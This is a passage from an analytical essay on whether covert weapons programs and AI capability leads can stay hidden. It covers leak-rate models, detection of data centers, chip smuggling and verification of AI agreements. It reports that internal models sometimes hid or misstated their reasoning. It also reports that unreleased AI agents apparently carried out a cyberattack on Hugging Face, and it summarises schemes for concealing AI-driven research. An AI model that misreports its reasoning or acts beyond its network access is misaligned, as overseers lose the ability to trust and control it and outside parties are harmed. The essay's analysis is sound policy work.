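Because of that choice, the model's rate is averaged over 30,000 employees, most of whom knew nothing, and should not be used for 300 people who all know the secret. If only 1,000 employees had known about PRISM, the same method would give a rate of about 123 in a million, and 300 insiders would have a 42 percent chance of a leak in 15 years. The 1,000 is an invented number, but the figure of 1.8 percent is probably far too low for a group in which everybody knows.

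Insiders also differ in what they can reveal and what they risk by doing so. A technician at Biopreparat could describe a fermenter, while Pasechnik could explain his institute's purpose. Hagen, drawing on the philosopher M Dentith, adds that the men who exposed Grimes's three scandals had not taken part in the wrongdoing but came across it while working for the institutions involved. The relevant group may therefore be the people in a position to find out, who are even harder to count than the people who know.

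The Manhattan Project fits Grimes's model badly. For the project's peak workforce of about 125,000, the model predicts one leak every two years. Four of the known Soviet spies worked at Los Alamos alone, so leaks there were more frequent than that. But the spies told only Moscow, and the American public learned nothing from them. Hagen argues that a leak does not always expose a secret, because people may ignore or disbelieve it. That happened at the CIA with the 1989 reports on Khan.

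A police state probably lowers the leak rate by watching its scientists and punishing their families, but none of Grimes's scandals occurred in one, so the model includes no estimate of this effect. The leak rate can also change suddenly. A constant rate would spread revelations evenly over the years, but the Iraqi engineer fled just after Iraq lost a war, and Soviet insiders began to talk as the Soviet system broke down.

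Grimes acknowledges that he left out detection from outside. In the simple version, a yearly rate of outside detection can be added to *Np*. Suppose that rate is 0.05, another invented number. Over 15 years, the chance of exposure rises from 83 to 92 percent for 30,000 insiders, and from 1.8 to 54 percent for 300. Nearly all the risk to a small group, such as the core team of an AI laboratory, could therefore come from buildings, purchases and intercepted messages, unless its real leak rate is much higher than Grimes's.

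### How well intelligence services did across many programs

Several political scientists have compared intelligence assessments of many countries. These comparisons are a better guide to a service's usual performance than a few famous failures, but their results seem to conflict.

Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount published a study in 2014 on why the United States misjudged nuclear weapons programs. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper that appears to be an early version of that study, examined 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. It found that the United States overestimated programs much more often than it underestimated them or got them right, mainly because existing policy distorted the analysis. Koch's magazine profile of Montgomery, *Weapons grade*, reports that he later counted overestimates in nine of 16 countries, including Libya, North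 Korea and Iran.

Bollfrass found nearly the opposite. He compared American, British, and East and West German Cold War assessments and judged the American and British ones correct well over 90 percent of the time. Among the errors since the 1960s, underestimates were ten times as common as overestimates. Assessments were less accurate for large programs and for those that imported much of their technology, and more accurate where the IAEA had stricter inspection rules.

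The studies' results probably differ partly because they count different things. Montgomery reports results for whole countries, while Bollfrass reports percentages of individual estimates. If a service makes 20 correct estimates of a country and one large overestimate, a count by country might record an error even though 95 percent of the estimates were correct.

Nicholas Miller's *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) examined close to 200 American assessments, made from 1957 to 1966, of whether other countries intended to build nuclear weapons. Nearly 80 percent of those that could be tested were correct. The assessments were highly inaccurate in the late 1950s but highly accurate in the 1960s, and Miller attributes the improvement to learning from early mistakes.

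*Separating isotope facts from fallacies* examined fewer countries in more detail. It scored assessments of India and Argentina and found that clear overestimates were a minority. Analysts habitually exaggerated only when they expected an arms race, and more information about a government's intentions did not necessarily make their assessments more accurate. The Indian case also shows that an assessment's apparent accuracy depends heavily on how it is scored. In 1969 British intelligence predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years. India tested a device five years and four months later, so the prediction was literally correct but not much use as a warning.

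A high success rate can also hide failures to detect covert programs, because most countries are not building a bomb. If 95 of 100 countries have no program, an intelligence service that always answers "no program" is right 95 percent of the time and misses all five that do.

None of these results gives the number of years between a program's start and a rival's first suspicion. An accurate assessment can also miss a secret facility entirely. In 1979 and 1980, British intelligence correctly judged that Argentina had no nuclear weapons program under way, but it did not know that Argentina was secretly building the enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu.

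## Could a large AI computing site be hidden?

The nearest AI counterpart to a secret enrichment plant would be a hidden data center, a building full of the specialized chips that train and run AI models. Gaining an *AI lead*, meaning AI systems substantially more capable than any rival's, takes a great many of these chips. The UN's Scientific Advisory Board noted in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) that the computing power used to train the most advanced models had roughly doubled every six months for a decade. The Board considered computing hardware easier to monitor than data or algorithms because it is bulky and mostly sits in large clusters.

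Analysts might see an AI computing site's building, cooling and power supply without recognizing its purpose, as happened with Iraq's calutron plant at Tarmiya. The site would also need chips, and the orders and shipments could expose it, as purchases exposed Iraq's germ program.

### What a data center looks like from outside

The research group Epoch AI maps large data centers from public sources, which according to TechSpot include land-use maps, permits for gas turbines, and satellite and aerial images of cooling equipment. The map includes Meta's Prometheus complex in New Albany, Ohio, which draws about 691 megawatts and has cost $18 billion to build. Meta isn't hiding Prometheus, but a secret site of that size would need similar amounts of power and cooling. In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the Federation of American Scientists recommends satellite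 images as an independent check because permits and company publications alone are not enough. A secretive owner would try to avoid producing permits or publications.

Cooling is the most useful clue, since nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares what sites of different sizes need. It measures size in *H100-equivalents*, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, and allows about one kilowatt of power for each.

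| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very, for a building of about 2,000 square meters |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have the same kind |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | Not at all; the whole site fits in a 12-meter container |

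In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do. So a row of cooling towers next to a small building is a good reason to look more closely.

Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts. Their main evidence is a computer program by Joshua Clymer that recognized every data center above that size in its sample and missed all four below it, the largest of which used 3.2 megawatts. The sample had none between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so it is unclear where in that range detection starts to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. The test also doesn't show how many ordinary buildings the program would wrongly flag, which matters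 when searching a whole country.

Electricity records have similar limits. A data center draws a large, steady load, but so do cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. One estimate puts the number of data centers worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts, few enough for analysts to check one by one, and at 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A rival government would also need the electricity company's records, which a state hiding a site would be unlikely to hand over.

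These thresholds assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can't rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider one of 100,000 difficult to conceal and call the range very uncertain. Their caution seems justified, because analysts failed to identify Tarmiya even though its transformers could have powered about 100,000 H100-equivalents.

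Analysts now have far more frequent images, but a covert data center has better cover than Tarmiya did because it looks just like a legitimate one. Epoch AI says that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it or how much they use it, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Analysts had a different problem with most nuclear sites. They can roughly estimate how much computing a data center does from its cooling equipment, but a bank's computers and a weapons laboratory's may need the same chillers.

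An owner might instead spread the chips over many small sites, but training a model across distant computers is much harder than training it in one place. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest successful distributed training run at about 0.1 percent of the scale of a leading model. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the technique to improve, which would make the size of any one building a less useful clue.

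### Counting the chips

The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all advanced AI chips, three firms supply the high-speed memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think governments could track every new chip from the factory to a monitored data center if they agreed to. Chips already sold are harder to find.

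Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Public research had located the sites that house about 3 million of them, or 15 percent. That share is a poor measure of how many chips outsiders could find, because Epoch AI was looking only for large sites that it could verify from public sources. It traced far more chips, 15.7 million, to the companies that owned them.

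A hidden cluster could contain at most roughly the 4.5 million chips that remain unaccounted for. About 1.12 million of them are in China, and 3.36 million belong to other owners, including smaller companies that Epoch AI has not listed separately. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these chips too, which would leave on the order of a million.

A single site with a million such chips would draw about 1,000 megawatts, more than Prometheus, so it would be very hard to hide. A realistic limit for one building is probably much lower. But the calculation also assumes that no company with a known stock of chips keeps some of them at a secret site. At least 12.7 million chips have a known owner but are not at any site Epoch AI has located. Most are presumably in ordinary data centers too small or obscure for its map, but a government could ask a company to set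 some aside without changing the ownership records.

The limit also depends on knowing how many chips exist and who bought them. *The H20 Problem*, by the Institute for Progress, an American policy group, reports that the Chinese company Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million advanced chip dies before the US government found out. A die is the piece of silicon at the heart of a chip. TSMC, the most important manufacturer in the supply chain, made the dies without knowing that Huawei was the real customer.

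### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's computing capacity and 3 percent of the world's.

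Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. To estimate the rest, Epoch AI had to assume what share of smuggling becomes public. It chose 25 percent as its central value, drawing partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent. The estimated total is therefore much less certain than a count of known shipments, and most of the known cases are still allegations.

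In the largest case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. According to the indictment, that company ordered far more servers than it could store or use. Iraq's excess imports of growth media were the same kind of evidence. Epoch AI also cites press reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, although Nvidia's checks at Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. In another case, a broker's $120 million order was so big that Nvidia sent staff to inspect the installation.

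The purchasing chains closely resemble those of Khan's network, with brokers and front companies in several countries. C4ADS (2026), the Washington nonprofit that worked with NTI on software for finding nuclear trade, traced some of them through Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data. It found that Chinese universities and institutes had bought 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million, and it found 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia worth about $13.4 million. The total is less than 1 percent of the sum in the Supermicro case. Public records can reveal a smuggling route, but evidently only a small part of the trade that uses it.

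None of this shows that China has a secret AI site. Reselling the chips is legal inside China, and reporters found dozens of vendors there, some of whom sold only a few dozen chips a month. The smuggling mainly hides how much computing power China has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the country's total only to within a factor of ten, partly because of smuggling and partly because Chinese companies also rent computers abroad.

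Epoch AI compares 660,000 H100-equivalents to what xAI, a leading American AI company, had at the time. A hidden site with 100,000 would have had about a seventh as many. Its owner would need much more efficient methods than its rivals to get ahead of them.

### The lithography prototype in Shenzhen

A country that could make its own advanced chips in secret would not need smugglers. The hardest machines to obtain are ASML's, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had finished a prototype of such a machine early that year in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. The team included former ASML engineers, some of whom worked under false names. The prototype produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips.

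The prototype filled most of a factory floor, yet the public learned of it only months after it was finished, from people who knew about the project. It is not known when foreign governments first suspected it. Satellite images would have been little help in finding it, because Shenzhen is full of electronics factories.

One prototype is still far from a secret supply of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a factory able to make frontier AI chips is currently too large and complex for anyone to hide, and the Reuters report doesn't contradict this. But the case for tracking chips depends on there being very few suppliers. If China brings its own machines into production, outsiders will have another supplier to watch, in a country that has already kept part of the work secret.

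### How much China could divert under an agreement

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group's *AI 2040* describes the proposal as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under this "Plan A", the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and put them in data centers that both sides could inspect, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) by Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview about the plan, say that about 99 percent of AI computing capacity is in large data centers that owners could declare.

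China could cheat by setting some chips aside before the agreement took effect. In its supplement on covert projects, the AI Futures Project estimates that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity (80 percent confidence interval) without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China starts a year before the agreement and runs the diversion well, and that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently.

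The AI Futures Project's scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029. If the agreement began then, those percentages would amount to between 200,000 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Even the lower figure is twice the size of the site that Koopmanschap and Barten consider difficult to conceal. The two estimates don't necessarily conflict, because the AI Futures Project counts all the diverted chips, which need not be in one building, and assumes roughly ten times as many chips worldwide.

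"Unambiguous evidence" is close to what earlier sections called confirmation. The United States might well suspect a diversion much sooner but be unable to prove it, as it was for 11 years with Khan's exports. It could also suspect a diversion that had not happened. Either problem could end the agreement.

The estimate is of little use for judging what China could hide today, because no such agreement exists and neither country has to declare its chips or let the other count them. American agencies would have to find a hidden site from outside, and IFP has urged them to develop better ways of doing so. But a government that is free to build data centers openly has less reason to hide one, and may gain more by concealing what an ordinary-looking data center is used for.

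### Why a stock of chips is not a running project

Chips stored in a warehouse need almost no power or cooling, and few people have to know about them. To gain a lead in AI, the owner has to install the chips and run them for long periods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale AI work as the use of thousands of chips for multiple months. During that time, the site draws power, gives off heat and needs repairs, and somebody has to develop the models. Libya had a similar problem with its centrifuge parts, which were easy to store but never became a working plant.

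The AI Futures Project's percentages therefore describe what China might acquire and don't account for the chance of later discovery. In the same scenario, the AI Futures Project gives a covert project less than a 10 percent chance of both staying undetected and progressing fast enough to win. Astral Codex Ten reports that a project with 1.5 percent of the world's capacity, slightly more than the top of the range, would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

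The length of time matters a great deal. Suppose that outsiders have a 10 percent chance of discovering a running site each year. The chance that it stays hidden for ten years is:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

If the yearly chance of detection is 20 percent, the chance of staying hidden for ten years falls to about 11 percent. Both rates are invented, and we can't get a better one from the historical cases. Biopreparat lasted about 18 years before a rival confirmed its purpose, so a state that controls its territory and its scientists might keep a site hidden for ten.

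The project may also need less time than the AI Futures Project expects. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability, and a secret team could use methods that others publish. The plan tries to limit this by slowing research into more efficient algorithms. If that failed, 1 percent of the world's chips could be enough to build something dangerous, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the smallest dangerous site to shrink over time. One proposal they reviewed would already have governments monitor any cluster of more than 16 H100s, and no satellite could pick out a cluster close to that size.

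Another objection, from a reader of the group's blog, is that China might sign the agreement and run a covert project even if it expected the project to fail, because the agreement would still slow down the United States. In that case, a low chance of success would not be enough to deter cheating.

### Who would know about a hidden site

An agreement would make it much easier to watch declared sites. Scher and Thiergart (2025) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Like the IAEA's routine inspections in Iraq before 1991, these checks would miss undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding such sites is the part of an agreement most likely to fail first.

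Baker and colleagues propose six ways to verify compliance. Three depend on security features in the chips, taps on the connections between them, or sensors that measure things like power use, and these help mainly at data centers that inspectors can enter. The other three, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence work, could also uncover a hidden site. Koopmanschap and Barten rely heavily on satellite images for large sites, while Baker and colleagues treat them as a less robust supplement, partly because they want methods that work against a state determined to conceal a violation.

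The table below lists the people most likely to notice signs of a hidden site. The list is inferred from the traces already described and is not taken from either paper.

| Group | What they would know | What they might not know |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and server makers, brokers | The size of the order and the first buyer | Where the chips ended up |
| Builders and cooling suppliers | The size of the site and its cooling capacity | Who would use it |
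| Electricity company staff | How much power the site draws | What the power is for |
| Technicians at the site | The type and number of chips | Which models run on them |
| AI researchers | What the models can do | Where the computers are |
| Senior officials or executives | That the project exists and why | Technical details |

Most of these people could believe they were working on an ordinary data center, much as most of Biopreparat's staff did not know what their research was for. A supplier or technician who talked to a foreign government might reveal a building and its approximate capacity. Probably only a researcher or a senior official could explain how it differed from other data centers.

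Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well whistleblower programs would work, because this depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. The success of interviews depends on how well those accomplices can lie. A small site has fewer people who could talk and less equipment to see, so human sources and satellites are both less useful for finding it.

Outsiders can also watch AI researchers, and some proposals for AI agreements include monitoring where they work. If several leading scientists left their jobs and stopped publishing, a rival would have some reason to suspect a secret project, as Flerov did in 1942.

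## Could an AI lead be hidden inside a known company or state project?

A company could hide an AI lead without a secret site. OpenAI and Anthropic train their models in large data centers, many of which appear on public maps, but outsiders can test only the models the companies release. A company that kept its best model to itself would hide the extent of a program whose existence and purpose are public, as the Pentagon did with stealth aircraft.

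### The argument for concealment

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a forum post that appears to date from 2025, imagines an AI company hiding an *intelligence explosion*. This is a period in which AI systems do most of the research on their own successors and capabilities grow extremely fast. Together with the historical cases, the post's reasoning gives this argument:

1. States have kept large weapons programs hidden for years.
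2. Few people need to know how advanced an AI project is, and fewer still if AI does the research.
3. A lead in AI could become decisive within months.
4. So a company or state could keep its lead hidden for long enough to use it.

The post also explains why a company might keep a breakthrough secret. Competitors who heard of it might race harder, and the company's own government might shut the company down or take it over. Foreign states would try harder to steal the model. The company would also depend less on customers if its best models were worth more to it doing research than sold as products. Even so, the post calls a secret intelligence explosion "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning."

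### Powers that companies lack

Most of the programs that stayed hidden for many years belonged to governments that could imprison people for talking. Khan's network had no security service guarding its workshops abroad, and it attracted suspicion within about two years. An AI company is closer to Khan's position because it can sue a former employee who breaks a confidentiality agreement, but it can't stop its researchers from quitting and taking what they know with them.

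A company also can't easily isolate its staff. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. Strict vetting would also shrink the talent pool, because by some measures nearly half of the best AI researchers come from China. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect that many researchers would struggle to get a security clearance and that removing Chinese nationals would drive talent abroad. General Groves faced a similar choice between strict vetting and speed at Los Alamos, and he put speed first.

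A government could take over an AI project and supply the missing powers. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study of AI security, told AI Frontiers that the strictest precautions need only cover the small groups that work directly on the most advanced models. Most employees never need to read a model's *weights*, the numbers produced by training that make up the finished system. These precautions protect the weights better than they protect knowledge of what the model can do, because anyone who uses the model learns that. The F-117 became harder to hide once it had to work with other units, and a model likewise becomes harder to hide when thousands of employees use it every day.

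Money is another obstacle. The post estimates that an intelligence explosion would cost $10 billion to $100 billion, but this is the middle of a range from $70 million to $2 trillion, so it is little more than a guess. Investors asked for such sums would want to know what they were buying. The post suggests that a company could raise money by selling weaker models to the public, or by giving a profitable industry such as quantitative finance limited access to better ones. Anthropic has since listed its shares on the stock market, and OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Both now have more investors to impress, which gives them a reason to show what they have.

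### How few people would need to know

Governments would find AI research hard to detect even if they had agreed to ban some of it. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, writes that it "appears more difficult to detect" than the past weapons programs that intelligence agencies looked for. Only the chips and data centers have a notable physical footprint, and the research needs relatively few chips. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed around half of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide.

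That figure covers inventing a method but not showing that it works in a large model. Scher notes that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, so researchers at a covert site would eventually need more chips and become easier to find. A known company already has the chips, and from outside, a test of a secret method looks like any other work in the same building.

The number of people is a greater difficulty. Scher puts the number of researchers who matter to frontier AI in the thousands if he counts only technical staff at the leading companies, and he considers tens of thousands reasonable overall. One company employs only some of them, but probably still far too many to trust them all with a secret.

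According to the forum post, AI could replace most of these people. A very small team of scientists might direct thousands of AI workers. The company could record every input and output of these AI workers and erase their memories. Managers could move junior researchers to other projects to avoid a suspicious wave of departures, and use AI to search staff computers for signs of whistleblowing. They could also give each employee an AI assistant that released only the information a task required. This would compartmentalize the work, as the Manhattan Project did, but with less lost productivity.

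The plan depends on the company controlling its AI workers. The post's author acknowledges in a footnote that storing everything an AI system writes doesn't amount to understanding what goes on inside it. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that the most advanced internal models sometimes left out their reasoning or gave a misleading account of it. If a company cannot follow its AI workers' reasoning, it cannot be sure they will keep its secrets.

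People might not believe an employee who did speak up. The author expects people to dismiss a claim such as "our AI is capable of massively speeding up research" as hype, because they have heard so much exaggeration about AI. One commenter replied that a whistleblower would need proof, such as logs of the model at work or a large set of internal messages. Scher suggests paying for information, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. Its program gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Rewards of that size would also attract people with invented stories.

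### Spies and thieves

Intelligence services have more ways than the public to find out what a company has. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026), published in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make human spies more important for two reasons. As AI makes satellite images and intercepted messages cheap to collect and analyze, every government will have them, so a well-placed human source will be a bigger advantage. AI will also flood electronic channels with convincing fakes, and a person inside an organization can say which messages are real.

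Mulligan says intelligence officers should be trying to learn, among other things, how well frontier models perform. He thinks AI researchers may be unusually open to recruitment, because many have mixed feelings about their work. Some might respond to an appeal to help the West beat China. Others worry more about AI destroying humanity and would want to hear that the recruiting country will develop it safely. The Soviet Union's best sources at Los Alamos were also volunteers acting from conviction.

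Mulligan is a former CIA case officer defending his old profession, and he was writing about what spies should do rather than what they have achieved. He also describes how AI will help security services follow foreign officers and spot secret meetings. He concedes that human intelligence becomes less valuable overall as fewer people have access to the information. If a handful of scientists ran the whole project, as the forum post imagines, a spy service would have very few people to recruit.

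A rival government could instead steal the model and run it to measure the lead directly. The most capable services have more than a thousand people working on cyber-espionage, according to AI Frontiers, and anyone with unrestricted access to a model's weights can copy them easily. Hendrycks and colleagues think that spying on most AI companies would take only one undiscovered flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging service, and that protection against a superpower is implausible. Keeping a model internal does prevent rivals from copying it by training another model on its public answers. But if Hendrycks and colleagues are right about security, a company's lead is much more likely to stay hidden from the public than from a major foreign government.

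### Estimating capability from computing power

Outsiders who know how many chips a company has can estimate how good its models should be. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of more than 95 percent between the computing power used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. But their chart covers models whose training computing power differed by a factor of about a thousand. Over such a wide range, the correlation can be this strong even when the estimate for any one model is far off, and the gap in computing power between two leading companies is much smaller than a thousandfold.

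The estimate also fails if the company has a better method that nobody else knows about. Suppose a secret improvement lets it get three times as much from each chip. The computing power used for leading models has doubled about every six months, so a threefold gain is worth:

log₂(3) × 6 months ≈ 9.5 months

An outsider who counted the chips correctly would therefore miss a lead of more than nine months. The threefold gain is an invented number, but *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, as saying that more efficient use of computing power seems to account for a very large part of the recent acceleration.

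Another clue discussed in the forum post is that a company might have far more computing power than its public products need. To calculate the excess, an outsider would have to know how much computing power each product uses and how many people use it. The company could also serve the public with small, cheap models and save most of its chips for internal research.

### Weeks of lead and years of concealment

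Epoch AI estimates that models hold the lead in capability for a median of about seven weeks, and that open models, which anyone can download, lag by about four months. The F-117's shape stayed secret for about ten years, and Biopreparat avoided specific suspicion for eight or nine. An AI company would therefore need to keep its lead secret for only a small fraction of that time.

Even a company that leaks badly might do this. Suppose outsiders have a 50 percent chance of discovering a hidden lead within a year, spread evenly over the year. The chances that it stays hidden for seven weeks and for four months are:

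0.5^(7/52) ≈ 0.91 and 0.5^(4/12) ≈ 0.79

But a lead that lasts seven weeks may be too short to be useful. The argument for concealment depends on a lead that keeps growing undetected. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of AI researchers that make progress ten times as fast, which would fit a decade of development into a year. In three months, such a project would make 30 months of ordinary progress while its rivals made three, so its lead would grow by 27 months.

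Nobody has shown that AI research can speed up this much. Scher notes that it is not publicly known how much a shortage of computing power would limit the speedup. A commenter on the forum post doubted that progress would jump suddenly, and thought strong competition and cheap models would reduce the value of being slightly ahead. The author replied that progress could be smooth inside a company and still look sudden from outside if the company kept releasing models at the same intervals while its research sped up.

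Epoch AI's figures are also based on released models. If two companies finish equally good models in the same week, but one releases its model immediately and the other spends seven weeks on safety tests, the public record shows a seven-week lead that never existed. If a company keeps its best model for internal use, a real lead may not appear in the public record. The figures are good evidence of what customers can buy, but weaker evidence of who is ahead.

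### What became known about unreleased models in 2026

In July 2026, a cyberattack hit Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own AI agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Mills attributes the attack to unreleased models.

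A company can prevent its AI systems from talking to journalists, but they may still expose the project by accident if it can't reliably confine them to its own network. This is a serious problem for the idea that AI workers keep secrets better than people do. The company also can't prepare a cover story for an incident it doesn't know about.

OpenAI chose to make the next disclosure. On 8 September it announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid motion that mathematicians had failed to answer for about 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) included a written proof and a version that a computer can check. OpenAI said it had been training the model since 28 August, according to N+'s *¿En Qué Consiste el Problema del Milenio 'Navier Stokes'?*. If so, the public learned of the model 11 days after training began,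 though OpenAI may have built it on older work.

*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) describes how Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, had spent almost a year on the problem before a breakthrough on 15 August. On 1 September OpenAI heard a rumor that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems. It responded by setting its new model to work on all the open ones, and had a solution four days later. News of unpublished work had therefore reached a competitor in 17 days, though not necessarily accurately.

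Buckmaster and Alpöge had also been putting their drafts into Codex, an OpenAI product. OpenAI said it had not seen their work before they published it and had not used specific user data to solve the problem, according to CNN's *OpenAI says it has solved one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’*. But it could not rule out that anonymized data from their use had helped improve its models. Buckmaster said he was not accusing anyone. Still, researchers who use a competitor's AI tools risk helping that competitor with their own work, a risk that had no equivalent in the weapons programs.

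A proof is better evidence of a hidden model than an employee's word, because mathematicians can check it. But it demonstrates only one ability, and a company that wanted secrecy would not publish it. Alpöge has since used an unreleased research version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an even more famous problem. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the volunteer communities behind the proof-checking software Lean said they had verified the proof. Outsiders know about both models because their owners let people show them off.

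In November, more than two dozen people inside the companies told Mills about the internal debates, and said that OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Some people at the companies wanted to stop releasing the most advanced models and use them only internally. They were concerned about safety rather than secrecy, but the result would look much like what the forum post imagines. When the post appeared, its author thought that internal models were rarely much better than public ones.

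Neither company has adopted such a policy, as Exame points out. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it did not stay within its instructions reliably enough, then released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. But on 24 November, Mills still described an OpenAI model behind hundreds of other proofs as unreleased. If this was the Navier–Stokes model, as seems likely, OpenAI had by then kept it internal for at least 11 weeks, longer than the median lead in Epoch AI's figures.

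So many sources talked that neither company can count on its staff to stay quiet. But the sources spoke anonymously, many wanted more caution, and Mills does not say how large the gap is. The public learned that stronger models existed but little about how much stronger they were.

Two days earlier, OpenAI had itself published internal scores for how well its models predict text or code before any specialized training, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The measure, *log-perplexity*, is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next. Lower scores are better. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a more recent model that began solving long-standing mathematical problems scored about 0.76, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical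 probability given to the correct next piece rose from about 40 to 47 percent.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also disclosed that these scores had begun to improve much faster in 2026. Outsiders had seen the new models and the proofs but had no direct measurement of the acceleration until OpenAI provided one. AI companies normally treat such figures as trade secrets, and other laboratories' figures are not available, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

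### A lead that does not exist

A rival government that can't see inside a company may believe the company has a lead when it doesn't. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states will sabotage a competitor's AI project rather than let it gain a decisive advantage. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could start with hackers covertly spoiling a training run and escalate to attacks on power plants or, in an extreme case, missile strikes on data centers.

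They argue that a state should expect sabotage "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk," so a mistaken belief would be enough. They warn that even rumors of a heavily fortified data center could cause alarm.

A simple calculation shows how little evidence might be needed. Let *p* be the probability that the rival really has a decisive lead, *L* the harm of letting it use that lead, and *C* the cost of sabotage, including any retaliation. If sabotage would work, it looks worthwhile when:

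p × L > C, or p > C / L

If *L* is 50 times *C*, a government would act on any probability above 2 percent. Those numbers are invented, but people who think superintelligence could decide the fate of their country will choose a very high value for *L*. They may also underestimate *C*. Sabotage is much riskier than a precaution like issuing gas masks, since attacking the data centers of a nuclear power could start a war.

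A company would keep quiet about its best work whether or not it was far ahead, so its silence would not reassure anyone. Human sources could also mislead. Mulligan warns that AI can already supply a would-be informant with a plausible life story, endless false reports, and fake photographs and documents to support them. Curveball invented Iraq's mobile germ factories without any of this help. A commenter on the forum post suggested that a company might spread fake leaks about intelligence explosions so that nobody would believe a real one. Some foreign analysts might believe the fake leaks.

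Better security could make false alarms more likely, because a foreign government without a spy inside a company has to guess whether the company has a great lead. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend protecting AI models against terrorists and against insiders who might release them out of conviction, but not against the best foreign spies, partly because trying to do so would raise the risk of escalation. But a spy who can report that a company has no lead can also steal its model if it does have one.

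Inspections could offer some of the same reassurance with less risk of theft. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could examine a project's code on site and report only whether it complied with agreed limits. Scher cautions that inspectors would have to be sure that the AI reviewed all the relevant code and that nobody had tricked it.

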